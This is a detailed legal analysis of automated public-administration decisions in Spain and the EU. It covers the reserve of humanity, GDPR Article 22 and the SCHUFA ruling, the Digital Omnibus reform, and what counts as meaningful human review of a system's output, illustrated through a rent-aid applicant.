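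Reserving only unfavourable decisions to staff is an attractive way to direct their scarce time to the people whom errors hurt most, but some decisions are both favourable and unfavourable. An award of 40 euros is unfavourable to somebody entitled to 80. If a housing budget covers nine hundred grants, a mistaken approval takes money from the next person on the list. Ana could receive the aid on the strength of her tax record, spend it, and later have to repay it because the payslip was right.

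### What the regional laws require

Catalonia's Law 26/2010 allows automated action only for acts that an authority can adopt with programming based on objective criteria and parameters. An income ceiling clearly meets this test, but a discretionary assessment of social need does not. The council could try to convert need into points for children, disability and rent, and then automate the points. This could be a lawful clarification or could unlawfully fetter the council's discretion, depending on how much individual judgement the rules on the supplement require. The law's wording also fits machine learning poorly, because nobody writes down the criteria that such a model applies.

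The Barcelona port authority's 2023 instruction, which Ponce Solé discusses alongside the Catalan rule, adds a practical test. The port may automate a decision on an application only if it applies published, objective criteria to information the applicant can know, so that she could predict the answer before applying.

Galicia goes into more detail in Article 12 of its Law 2/2025, headed "reserve of humanity and human review", which covers the regional administration and its public sector (BOE, 2025). When an AI system only supports a decision, the head of the competent body must validate the result. When the system acts alone, the decision must not require a subjective assessment of the circumstances or a legal interpretation. The ban on legal interpretation could exclude even a rule-bound decision, because somebody may have to interpret the law to know whether a bonus counts as income.

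As an exception, AI may decide such cases alone if the competent body has approved instructions that define the ordinary cases in detail and without ambiguity. The system must follow those instructions, be unable to change without supervision, and give people the information they need to understand and contest the result. This applies the idea of weighing once for everybody. Under a separate rule, if an output is irreversible or hard to reverse, or could endanger life or a person's physical or psychosocial integrity, a person must validate it and a person must take the final decision.

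Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *O despregamento da intelixencia artificial nas comunidades autónomas*, doubts that this is a true reserve. He argues that a true reserve would bar AI from some fields altogether, whereas Galicia bars it from none, so an administration can escape the restriction by adding human validation and calling the decision semi-automated. The disagreement is partly about definitions. He is right if a reserve means excluding AI, but the rule on irreversible effects qualifies if the term means excluding full automation, as it does in Ponce Solé (2025). His practical concern holds under either definition, because much depends on what the person validating the decision actually does.

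Article 12 applies only to AI systems, so a fixed-rule program remains under Galicia's 2019 law on digital administration. Lex.gal's *Lei 2/2025, do 2 de abril* (2025) lists the original version of the 2025 law as running from 2 April to 23 December 2025, so a lawyer relying on Article 12 today should check the consolidated text.

The Madrid region is preparing a law that links human control to risk. According to the regional AI office's assessment of a draft, Comunidad de Madrid's *Informe de adecuación sobre el Borrador del Anteproyecto de Ley* (2026), the draft attributes every decision to the competent body, demands reasons, and requires human supervision in proportion to risk, with a real ability to correct or annul the result. The text that the region put out for consultation also sets "maximum automation" as an aim and defines agentic AI systems as ones that can take decisions or carry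 out actions, so the region evidently does not expect an official to take every step. The proposal was still a preliminary draft, and not yet binding, in May 2026, the date of Comunidad de Madrid's *Memoria extendida del análisis de impacto normativo* (2026).

Unlike Article 41, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which Ponce Solé quotes, allows a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (room for its own judgement on whether the legal conditions exist). Under that rule, Ana's council would need specific permission even to automate the income test, and it could not automate the supplement at all. Because section 35a is an ordinary statute, the German legislature can make exceptions in other laws.

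### The Charter of Digital Rights and the 2026 guide

At national level, the doctrine appears only in non-binding texts. The Charter of Digital Rights, which the Government adopted in 2021, reserves discretionary decisions to people unless the rules provide for automated decisions with adequate safeguards. This exception is broad, since "the rules" might include regulations as well as statutes. The Charter also includes a right to ask for human supervision and intervention, and to challenge AI decisions that affect one's person or property.

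The November version of the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Guía para la adopción ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) lists four principles that the ministry calls non-negotiable. The first is that AI does not replace human decision-making. Under this principle, responsibility, professional judgement and the final administrative decision always rest with people. It makes no exception for rule-bound powers or favourable outcomes.

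Read literally, the ministry guide's statement that the final decision should "rest with people" conflicts with a statute that permits acts in which no public employee takes part. The conflict is only partial, because the guide covers AI and not the fixed-rule programs behind most automated acts in Spain. The social security system, for example, can keep recognising pensions automatically without contradicting the guide. One could also read "rest with people" as referring to responsibility, which Article 41 already assigns to named bodies, but that reading is strained because the guide mentions the final decision separately from responsibility.

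The guide and the statute still conflict over AI systems that decide alone. There the statute prevails, because a ministry cannot repeal an act of parliament with a guide. Under Law 40/2015, even breaching a binding internal instruction does not in itself invalidate an administrative act, so Ana could not win an appeal by citing the guide alone. The guide may matter more before any dispute, when a council writes a contract for an AI system or budgets staff time for it. A council that follows the guide will assign an official to the final step of every AI-assisted case, including many where no statute requires one.

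### Three cases

The positions give different answers on when a person must decide:

| Position | Speeding fine from a camera | Benefit granted automatically | Removal of a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| People take discretionary decisions | Not needed if the law fixes the fine | Not needed for an income test; needed for an assessment of need | Needed |
| Article 41 alone | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
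| Human control follows risk | Not needed if the driver can easily contest it | Usually not needed | Needed |
| Presumption of fallibility | Needed for every fine | Not needed for a rule-bound benefit | Needed |

Speeding fines are the hardest case for the presumption of fallibility. Every fine is unfavourable, so limiting human review to unfavourable decisions would not reduce the work. Officials would have to review millions of files in which a camera compared a car's speed with the limit, and they would probably end up confirming them in bulk. It makes more sense to involve a person when the driver raises something the camera could not record, such as an injured passenger on the way to hospital. Labour inspectors must similarly take over a file when the employer's defence relies on new facts. When a penalty has no fixed amount, a person has to set it, because the top of the statutory range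 is often ten times the bottom and the criteria for choosing within it are vague, as Huergo Lora notes.

In existing practice, whether a benefit decision is automated depends more on whether software can verify the conditions than on whether the benefit is granted. A Galician resolution of December 2020, which Ponce Solé cites, automated both the award and the refusal of an employment aid where the system could check the requirements by itself. If Ana's tax record were the only evidence, her case would fit this model and almost nobody would object to an automatic award. But her case also involves a payslip, so software can't simply look up whether she meets the requirement. On Ponce Solé's view, the supplement would need an official's decision even if it were awarded.

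Almost everybody would want a person to decide whether to take a child from her parents, but the usual legal categories don't explain why very well. A Spanish authority removes a child after finding that she lacks the care she needs. Traditional doctrine treats this finding as the application of a vague legal concept with one correct answer, so the power is formally closer to a rule-bound one than to a discretionary one. A rule that reserved only strictly discretionary decisions to people could therefore leave out the gravest decision of the three. Ponce Solé avoids this problem by extending his proposed reserve to any margin of appreciation that involves value judgements, and Galicia does so by considering irreversible harm.

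The distinction between favourable and unfavourable decisions also fails here. Suppose a model screens reports of child neglect and wrongly closes one as low risk. The child stays in danger, but the parents are content and there is no adverse act, so a presumption of fallibility would not require anyone to review the decision.

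## The data-protection rule on decisions made solely by machines

Article 22 of the GDPR already binds every public body in Spain, whereas the reserve of humanity is a doctrine that Spanish courts may or may not adopt. With three exceptions, the article protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using someone's data to evaluate or predict something about them. The article covers both rule-bound and discretionary powers, and it applies to an old payment program as much as to a language model.

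### What counts as such a decision

According to the EU Court of Justice, the article applies only when a case meets three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have the required effect on a person.

"Decision" has its own meaning in EU law, so the Spanish distinction between preparatory acts and final decisions does not determine what counts as one. The refusal of Ana's rent aid is plainly a decision. So is the closing of an incomplete application, which the General Treasury of the Social Security has automated. An automated letter asking Ana for a missing document is less clearly a decision, mainly because she can still answer it and has lost nothing yet.

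The second condition fails if an official really considers the case before deciding, though how much consideration is enough is a separate question. The software need not be sophisticated, since profiling is only one form of automated processing under the article. The guidelines on automated decisions that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018 support this reading, with the example of a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence. A narrower reading is possible, because recital 71 of the GDPR describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, and a program that compares 14,200 with 15,000 hardly evaluates Ana in that sense.

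The same guidelines give the denial of a housing benefit as an example of a legal effect, which is very close to Ana's case. A fine or an award also changes a person's legal position, and nothing in the text limits Article 22 to unfavourable outcomes. A council that automated only its approvals, as Tahirí Moreno proposes, would still need an exception for them, although few people will complain about an approval unless it is for less than they expected.

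Inspection targeting is harder to classify. A model that puts Ana's landlord on a list of suspected illegal tourist lets does not alter his rights. Under the guidelines, the relevant factors are how far a decision affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. One visit from an inspector will rarely meet that standard. Yearly visits because a model ranks a neighbourhood as suspicious might meet it, as might a flag that freezes Ana's payments during an investigation. Recital 71 lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions, so the drafters evidently thought some of these tools could fall within the article.

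Article 22 protects only natural persons. If a program refuses a terrace licence to a limited company, the company cannot rely on Article 22, but a self-employed café owner who files the same application can. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 and the common procedure statute still protect the company, because they apply whoever the applicant is. If a director's personal debts counted against the company, the data are personal but the refusal is addressed to the company. To rely on Article 22, the director would have to show that the refusal significantly affected him.

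### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case, C-634/21, concerns SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan by comparing that person statistically with others who share certain characteristics. It supplies the resulting score to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers after SCHUFA had supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to delete entries OQ thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

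OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ then sued in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

The Court ruled on 7 December 2023 that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a credit score, if a third party "draws strongly" on that score to establish, implement or terminate a contractual relationship with the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and readily treated the score as profiling. On the third condition, that the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

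The main reason was that treating only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would know how the score was produced but have no duty under Article 22, and the lender might have that duty but lack the information, so OQ would be unable to get an explanation from either.

In SCHUFA, the Court also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected does not invoke it. This settled an old dispute over whether the words "right not to be subject" gave only a right to object, which would have let a council automate its refusals and involve a person only when an applicant protested. A council that automates refusals without a valid exception therefore breaches the GDPR from the first refusal.

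### Scores inside the administration

Suppose a regional housing agency rates every rent-aid applicant from 0 to 100 for the likelihood that their declared income is wrong, and sends the ratings to town councils. Ana's council refuses nearly every applicant rated above 80. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the agency makes an automated decision when it produces the rating. It therefore needs its own exception and must give Ana the safeguards, even if a councillor signed the refusal.

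The Court's wording refers to contractual relationships, whereas a council grants rent aid by a unilateral act. This difference should matter little, because the prohibition in Article 22 does not mention contracts and losing a benefit can be at least as serious as losing a loan.

The analogy is less certain when a council produces ratings of applicants for its own caseworkers to use. No third party is involved, and the council holds both the rating and the information behind it. A judge could therefore decline to treat the rating as a separate act and ask only whether the caseworker's decision was really automated. The result may be the same for Ana, since a caseworker who nearly always follows the rating adds little under either approach.

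Austria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled on a case of this sort two weeks after SCHUFA. The public employment service had a program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups, and its counsellors made the final decision. A lower court had held that the counsellors' role was enough to take the program outside Article 22. The higher court set that ruling aside and sent the case back, because whether Article 22 applied depended on how far the estimate determined what the counsellors did.

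The Court of Justice gave no figure for "draws strongly". Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but a council whose officials reject a quarter of the ratings cannot tell from the judgment whether it draws strongly on them. It is also unclear which inputs count. The council gets Ana's income of 14,200 euros from the tax authority's computer and relies on this figure completely. If complete reliance were the only test, every extract from a public register would be an automated decision. The better view is that SCHUFA concerns evaluations and forecasts about a person, not recorded facts.

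An agent's draft decision is closer to a score than to a register extract. If an agent weighs Ana's payslip against her tax record, concludes that she earns too much and drafts a refusal that officials sign almost every time, the draft determines the outcome at least as much as SCHUFA's score did. Article 22 may well cover that arrangement, even though Article 41 does not because an official signs.

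### The exceptions open to a public body

The first exception allows an automated decision that is necessary for a contract with the person. A council might use it for municipal swimming pool membership, but not for rent aid, fines or licences, because these are not contracts.

The second is explicit consent, which the person must give freely. According to Recital 43 of the GDPR, this is unlikely when there is a clear imbalance of power, for example when a public authority asks for the consent. A council could perhaps offer Ana a fast automated route alongside an ordinary one in which an official decides. But her consent would not be very free if the ordinary route took six months and her rent was due on the first of the month.

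Public bodies therefore depend mostly on the third exception, in Article 22(2)(b). It covers decisions authorised by an EU or national law that also lays down suitable measures to safeguard the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. Public bodies need this authorisation in addition to the ordinary legal basis for using personal data. Under Spain's Organic Law 3/2018 on data protection, an authority that relies on a public-interest task needs a power conferred by statute. A statute giving the council powers over housing may meet that requirement without addressing whether a machine may decide.

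For decisions based on contract or consent, the GDPR lists the minimum safeguards: human intervention, a chance for the person to express a view, and a way to contest the decision. It contains no such list for decisions authorised by law. The Court largely filled this gap in SCHUFA, where it said the measures an authorising law must provide include these three safeguards, sound mathematical or statistical methods, and steps to minimise and correct errors.

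### Whether Article 41 is such a law

If Article 41 of Law 40/2015 is an authorising law in this sense, every Spanish administration already has the permission it needs. If it isn't, another law must authorise each type of automated decision, and many councils probably have no such law to rely on.

Article 41 arguably gives the authorisation by law that Article 22 requires. Parliament enacted it, and Huergo Lora reads it as a general permission. Article 22 does not require a separate law for each procedure, and the safeguards need not all appear in one article. Article 41 makes named bodies responsible for supervision, quality control and appeals, while Law 39/2015 gives Ana a hearing, reasons and an appeal. On this argument, these rules together let her express a view and contest the outcome, and an official who decides her appeal supplies the human intervention.

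The opposing argument relies on the requirement that the law both authorise the decision and lay down the safeguards. The functions listed in Article 41 are internal to the administration, and none of them gives Ana a right. Recital 71 refers to decisions "expressly authorised" by law, and Article 41 fits that description poorly because it names no type of decision and no data. The appeal is also a weaker safeguard than it looks, because Article 41 does not require a person to decide it.

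The Spanish Constitutional Court strengthened this position in May 2019, when it struck down a provision that let political parties collect data on people's political opinions. It held that the statute itself had to contain adequate safeguards or refer precisely to rules of sufficient legal rank that contained them, and that the legislature could not postpone setting them. That case concerned sensitive data, so it does not decide the question for an income figure, but its criticism closely fits Article 41.

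Other Spanish rules can support either side. Parliament has adopted specific provisions on automated decisions for tax, social security and labour inspection, which it might have thought unnecessary if Article 41 were enough. But those provisions also adapt automation to their own procedures, and the tax provision is older than the GDPR. The safeguards that Article 13 of Royal Decree 203/2021 requires of central government closely follow the wording of Article 22(2)(b). The Government seems to have noticed that safeguards were missing, but it added them by decree and only at state level.

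The stricter view is more persuasive, especially since SCHUFA. Article 41 can supply the authorisation, but neither it nor the general rules on appeals clearly guarantees a right to have a person review an automated refusal. The Court of Justice has yet to rule on a clause this general, so a council that relies on Article 41 alone is taking a risk. It could reduce the risk with a bylaw that describes the automated decision, lists the data and entitles every applicant to review by an official. Under recital 41 of the GDPR, the legal basis in national law does not always have to be an act of parliament, provided it is clear, precise and foreseeable. A Spanish court might still object that a bylaw ranks too low in the legal hierarchy.

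The Spanish data protection agency cannot fine a council that breaches Article 22, but it can declare an infringement and order the council to change its system. Ana may have a more useful remedy in administrative law. Under Law 39/2015, an administrative act is void if it infringes a fundamental right that the Constitutional Court protects through individual appeals, and data protection is one of those rights. If Ana shows that Article 22 prohibited the decision refusing her application, she could argue that the decision is void, and there is no time limit for doing so. Courts would probably not accept that every breach of the GDPR makes a decision void, but the argument is stronger for a prohibited decision than for a late privacy notice.

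### Sensitive data

Article 22(4) adds a condition for decisions based on the GDPR's special categories of data, which include data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade-union membership and sexual orientation. A solely automated decision may be based on such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if a proportionate law provides a basis for it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards. Spain's data protection law requires a statute for the public-interest ground, so a bylaw is not enough. Since the 2019 ruling, the statute must also address the safeguards.

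A council may handle such data without noticing. The supplement to Ana's rent aid might depend on a child's disability, which is obviously health data. Less obviously, her payslip may show a deduction for union dues or a payment for sick leave. The Court of Justice held in a Lithuanian case in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive fact are themselves sensitive. A fixed-rule program that reads only the gross salary does not base its decision on the union or sick-leave lines. A language model given the whole payslip might take the sick leave into account, for example by assuming that her income will fall, and the council could find it difficult to prove that it did not. Removing those lines before the model receives the document would be safer.

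### Police forces and EU institutions

Police forces, prosecutors and prisons follow Directive 2016/680 when they process data to prevent, investigate or punish crime. Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and guarantees at least human intervention. Neither consent nor a contract is enough. Article 14 of Spain's Organic Law 7/2021, which implements the directive, requires express authorisation by EU law or by a rule with the rank of statute, and Article 41 would clearly not meet that requirement. The directive also prohibits profiling that discriminates against people on the basis of sensitive data. A council that fines somebody for noise normally remains under the GDPR, because the offence is administrative.

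EU institutions are covered by a separate regulation, 2018/1725. Its Article 24 repeats Article 22 of the GDPR almost word for word, except that any law authorising the decision must be EU law. According to a recital in a draft by the Council of the EU (2026), case law requires provisions of the two regulations that follow the same principles to be interpreted in the same way. The SCHUFA judgment should therefore apply to an EU agency that scores job candidates as it does to a town council.

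### The attempted reform

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that it presented as simplification. Its version of Article 22, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), replaced the "right not to be subject" to an automated decision with a rule allowing decisions based solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three exceptions applied. The Commission also loosened the contract exception, so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

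The first change, from a prohibition with three exceptions to a permission under three conditions, was smaller than it looked, because both versions cover the same cases. The wording can still decide a doubtful case, since judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly. The second change was more substantial. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objected on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) that it weakened the test of necessity. If necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, the company can justify automation by building its business model around it. This objection is fair for lenders and insurers but matters less for public bodies, which seldom use the contract exception.

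In February 2026, the member states' first draft of their Council position removed the Commission's proposed change on fully automated decisions, the German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *Datenschutz-Reform*. EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The removal lasted about two months. On 17 April, at the request of several governments, the Council of the EU's note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) brought back an amended Article 22 meant to preserve both the prohibition and the individual right. The draft that the Council circulated on 21 May restored the "right not to be subject" and kept the safeguards and the rule on sensitive data. Its recital 38 still provided that the fact that a human could make a decision does not rule out automating it under the contract exception, so companies would have kept the part of the reform most useful to them.

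The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June note on the next draft, lists the draft's simplifications to the GDPR, and Article 22 is not among them. The member states agreed their negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026. Summaries by the technology-law society SCL and in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describe changes on pseudonymised data, excessive requests and data breaches, but do not mention Article 22 either. The mandate may leave the article alone, or it may keep the May wording, which changed so little that a summary could easily omit it. The exception for decisions authorised by law stayed the same in every version from the Commission's proposal to the May draft, so none of them would have resolved the question about Article 41.

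According to Cybernews' *EU AI data plan could open Europeans’ data to Big Tech*, the more controversial part of the mandate would treat the processing of personal data for AI as a legitimate interest of companies, which the privacy group noyb strongly opposes. Ana's council could not use this basis when it decides on rent aid, because the GDPR does not let public authorities rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks.

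The European Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin only once Parliament has done so. Until the two institutions agree on a text, Article 22 applies in its 2016 form.

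## What counts as real human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a public body can avoid it by having a person take part in each decision. The article does not specify how much that person must do. If clicking to approve a decision were enough, any public body could avoid the prohibition without anyone reviewing its decisions.

Under the 2018 guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities, a controller (the body responsible for processing the data) cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". An official who routinely applies a program's output and never influences the result does not count as human involvement. To count, she must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

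These few sentences leave many questions open, such as how long the official needs, or what happens if her manager dislikes disagreement. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a note that the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) published in March 2024, addresses several of them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), covers the practical side at more length. The EDPS oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data.

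None of the three documents is binding, and the EDPS even disclaims any legal interpretation. But the AEPD's note is a fair guide to what a regulator would ask, because the AEPD would handle a complaint from Ana unless she lives in Catalonia, the Basque Country or Andalusia, which have their own authorities. Levitina (2024) points out in *Los seres humanos en la toma de decisiones automatizada* that the GDPR makes controllers responsible for providing meaningful human involvement but sets no quality requirements for the people who provide it.

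### Six conditions

The guidelines, the note and the EDPS paper divide the subject differently, but between them they support a test with six conditions.

| Condition | What it requires in a rent-aid case | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The official can change the outcome | Every change needs a permission that managers rarely give |
| Competence | She knows the rules on rent aid and the program's usual mistakes | Nobody has ever shown her a case that the program got wrong |
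| Information | She can see the file, the grounds for the proposal and what the program ignored | Her screen shows a score and two buttons |
| Time | She can read what the case calls for before the decision takes effect | Her caseload leaves a few seconds per file |
| Independence | She can disagree at no cost to herself | Managers hold disagreements against her |
| Record | The council can show that she considered this case | The log contains only a name and a time |

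The AEPD uses the example of a prison officer to illustrate a lack of authority. An algorithm predicts whether an inmate will reoffend, the prediction goes into a report, and a judge uses the report to decide on parole. The officer who has to carry out the decision may know the inmate well, but he cannot change the prediction or the decision, so his presence doesn't make either one less automated.

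In a town council, the person with authority to decide is often not the person who reads the file. The case officer studies the applicant's documents but only proposes a decision, while the mayor can decide but may sign fifty documents without reading them. The guidelines seem to be written for a single person who does both. The officer and mayor together can reasonably count as human involvement if the officer is free to depart from the program's draft and the mayor normally follows her proposal, because the officer then has a real influence on the result. If the software sends its draft straight to a mayor who signs without reading, no one has checked the applicant's documents before the decision.

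Under the information condition, according to the AEPD, the reviewer should know not only the file but also how the authority collected the input data, what assumptions the model is built on and which circumstances it leaves out. Nobody can fully meet that standard with a language model, since even its developer cannot list everything that influenced an answer. A workable reading is that the official needs enough material to reach her own conclusion about Ana's income, as well as a fair idea of where the model tends to fail.

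A reviewer needs enough time to read the material. In the note's example, someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a working day has to read about 21 pages a minute. The review must also happen before the decision is sent. If an official looks at a case after the program has sent the refusal, her review is a kind of appeal, which is useful but does not make the original decision hers.

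Independence is the condition organisations most easily undermine by accident. The AEPD mentions limits on how many outputs staff may dispute, and reluctance to question an expensive system. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups. Advisers could override the result, but according to the EDPS they were overworked and poorly trained, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In Australia, the Robodebt program compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data, much as Ana's council compares her two figures. Staff were supposed to review the resulting debt notices, but their performance targets rewarded volume.

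The EDPS concludes that reviewers also need "fitting intentions", and Levitina proposes that controllers set criteria for reviewers' moral character. A council cannot reliably test character when it assigns staff to rent aid, but it can remove targets under which officials are penalised for being careful.

Unlike the other five conditions, the record serves to prove involvement. An official who studies Ana's payslip and writes nothing down has still been involved, but the GDPR's accountability principle obliges the council to demonstrate that it complies, and without a record it can show only that somebody clicked. Under the 2018 guidelines, controllers should describe the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it happens, in their data protection impact assessment, the study of risks that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. This general description would not prove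 that anyone looked at Ana's case. Law 39/2015 excludes notes and drafts from the administrative file, so the council has to create the proof deliberately. One sentence could be enough, such as "payslip includes a one-off bonus, tax figure accepted".

For Article 22, it makes sense to ask whether the official could have changed the outcome and really considered doing so. The EDPS calls oversight meaningful when it improves the quality of decisions, but that would be a poor legal test, because a careful official who confirms a batch of correct proposals decides the cases without improving them. A cautious council could also adopt the EDPS's suggestion that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it decided alone.

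### Three officials

An official who approves 200 proposals between eight in the morning and one in the afternoon has ninety seconds for each. In that time she can easily confirm that a tax figure of 9,000 euros is below the ceiling of 15,000, but she cannot open Ana's payslip, work out whether it includes overtime and decide which figure to believe.

The average can mislead, though. If the official spent thirty seconds on each of 180 simple files, she would have ten and a half minutes for each of the other twenty. To show that she worked this way, the council would need a log of how long each file was open. It would also have to explain who selected the twenty. If the program did, any difficult case it misclassified as simple would have received only thirty seconds of review.

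A colleague in another department can accept a proposal with one click, but has to write a justification and find a superior to countersign it whenever she disagrees. She meets every condition on paper, but disagreeing takes twenty minutes that her caseload may not allow. Asking for reasons is not wrong in itself, and Law 39/2015 already requires them when an authority departs from its own precedents or from the opinion of an advisory body. But a program is not an advisory body, and an official who must defend only her disagreements starts from the assumption that the program is right. A one-line reason would probably do little harm, while the countersignature could seriously weaken her independence. Asking for a one-line reason whether she agrees or disagrees would remove the imbalance.

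An official who sees a risk score of 83 but not the file behind it does not count as real human involvement, even if she is well trained, unhurried and free to disagree, because she has no basis for a different view. After SCHUFA, producing the score may itself be the automated decision. The case is less clear when an official could open the file but rarely does. Under the guidelines, the official must actually influence the decision, so access alone should not be enough. If the logs show that she opened 4 files out of 300, the council would struggle to show real human involvement in the other 296 decisions.

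### Do reviewers notice errors?

An official can meet all six conditions and still miss a system's mistake. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The AI Act mentions this bias by name in its article on human oversight. Much of the older evidence comes from medicine and aviation. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 experiment on electronic prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9 per cent when the system wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for the patient. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

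Agudo and colleagues tested whether the timing of a system's advice matters. They imitated the screen of RisCanvi, the tool Catalan prisons use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. On that screen, an official sees the tool's assessment and can confirm or modify it.

In the first experiment, 150 Spanish adults recruited online each read three criminal cases with seven witness statements, which pointed towards guilt in some cases and innocence in others. A supposed AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the last. One group saw the rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own verdict. The other group gave their verdict before they saw the rating.

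When the rating was wrong, 66.2 per cent of the people who judged before seeing it gave the right verdict, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who had already seen it. Most of this advantage disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or modify it. At that step, 43.2 per cent of them chose the right answer, compared with 34.2 per cent of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

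Surprisingly few participants, only 25 of the 150, accepted the wrong rating. The screen offered high, medium and low, so the published figures imply that 67 people settled on "medium", more than the 58 who answered correctly. Some of them would have been unsure anyway, but the wrong advice seems to have created doubt more often than it persuaded people. This limits what a council can learn from the experiment, because a rent-aid official can only grant or refuse, and nobody knows which way the doubters would have gone.

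The second experiment used 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers removed the ambiguous witness statements, so the answer should have been clear to anyone who read the case. The AI was wrong in three of the nine cases. When the witnesses in those cases pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18.1 on average, and people who had already seen the wrong rating put it at 28.2. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. Both groups still leaned towards the correct answer on average, but when they had to confirm or modify the rating, only about 30 per cent of each group got all three cases right.

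In the first experiment, 63.2 per cent of participants who saw correct advice before judging were right in both of the other cases, against 35.1 per cent of those who judged unaided. There was no significant difference in the second experiment. So people who judge before seeing advice may lose some of the benefit when the advice is good, though the evidence for this is weak.

Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should decide first, the AI should offer a second opinion, and a third party should settle any disagreement. In Ana's council, the caseworker would write down her own finding on the income before opening the program's draft. This uses some of the staff time the software was meant to save, so it is easiest to justify for files with contradictory evidence.

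Older studies that the team reviews also suggest that people judge better when they form their own view before seeing the algorithm's. In 2019 Green and Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and the predictions were most accurate when people made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues asked people to identify the main carbohydrate in a dish. Answering before seeing the advice reduced the influence of wrong advice but did not eliminate it.

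### Officials, stereotypes and discrimination

In 2022, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments that came closer to the work of a housing department than asking laypeople to judge invented crimes does. Participants had to assess a teacher with the help of a prediction that contradicted other evidence about the teacher's performance. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, others that a human expert had. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert in either the first experiment (605 people) or the second (904 people).

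The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again regardless of the prediction's source. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Green and Chen found something similar in 2019: participants agreed more with high-risk predictions for black defendants and with low-risk predictions for white defendants.

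For the third experiment, the two researchers recruited 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who showed neither extra deference to the algorithm nor selective adherence. The Dutch tax authority, partly relying on an algorithm, had recently been found to have wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. The researchers suspect that this scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not last or hold in other countries. The experiments also compare a machine's advice with an expert's, so they do not show that officials resist bad advice in general, because officials who trusted both sources too much would produce the same result.

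A newer experiment, published in 2025 by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and summarised by the EDPS, gives less reason for optimism. It involved 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some decided without recommendations, some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others received them from a system without that correction. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had spelled those interests out.

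This is compatible with the Dutch results, because a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot easily detect discrimination, which is usually a pattern across files. An official checking the BOSCO program's refusal of one widow would have had to recalculate her entitlement to notice anything wrong, and would still not have known about the other widowed applicants. A council therefore needs someone to check results by group, a task for the body that handles quality control under Article 41 of Law 40/2015.

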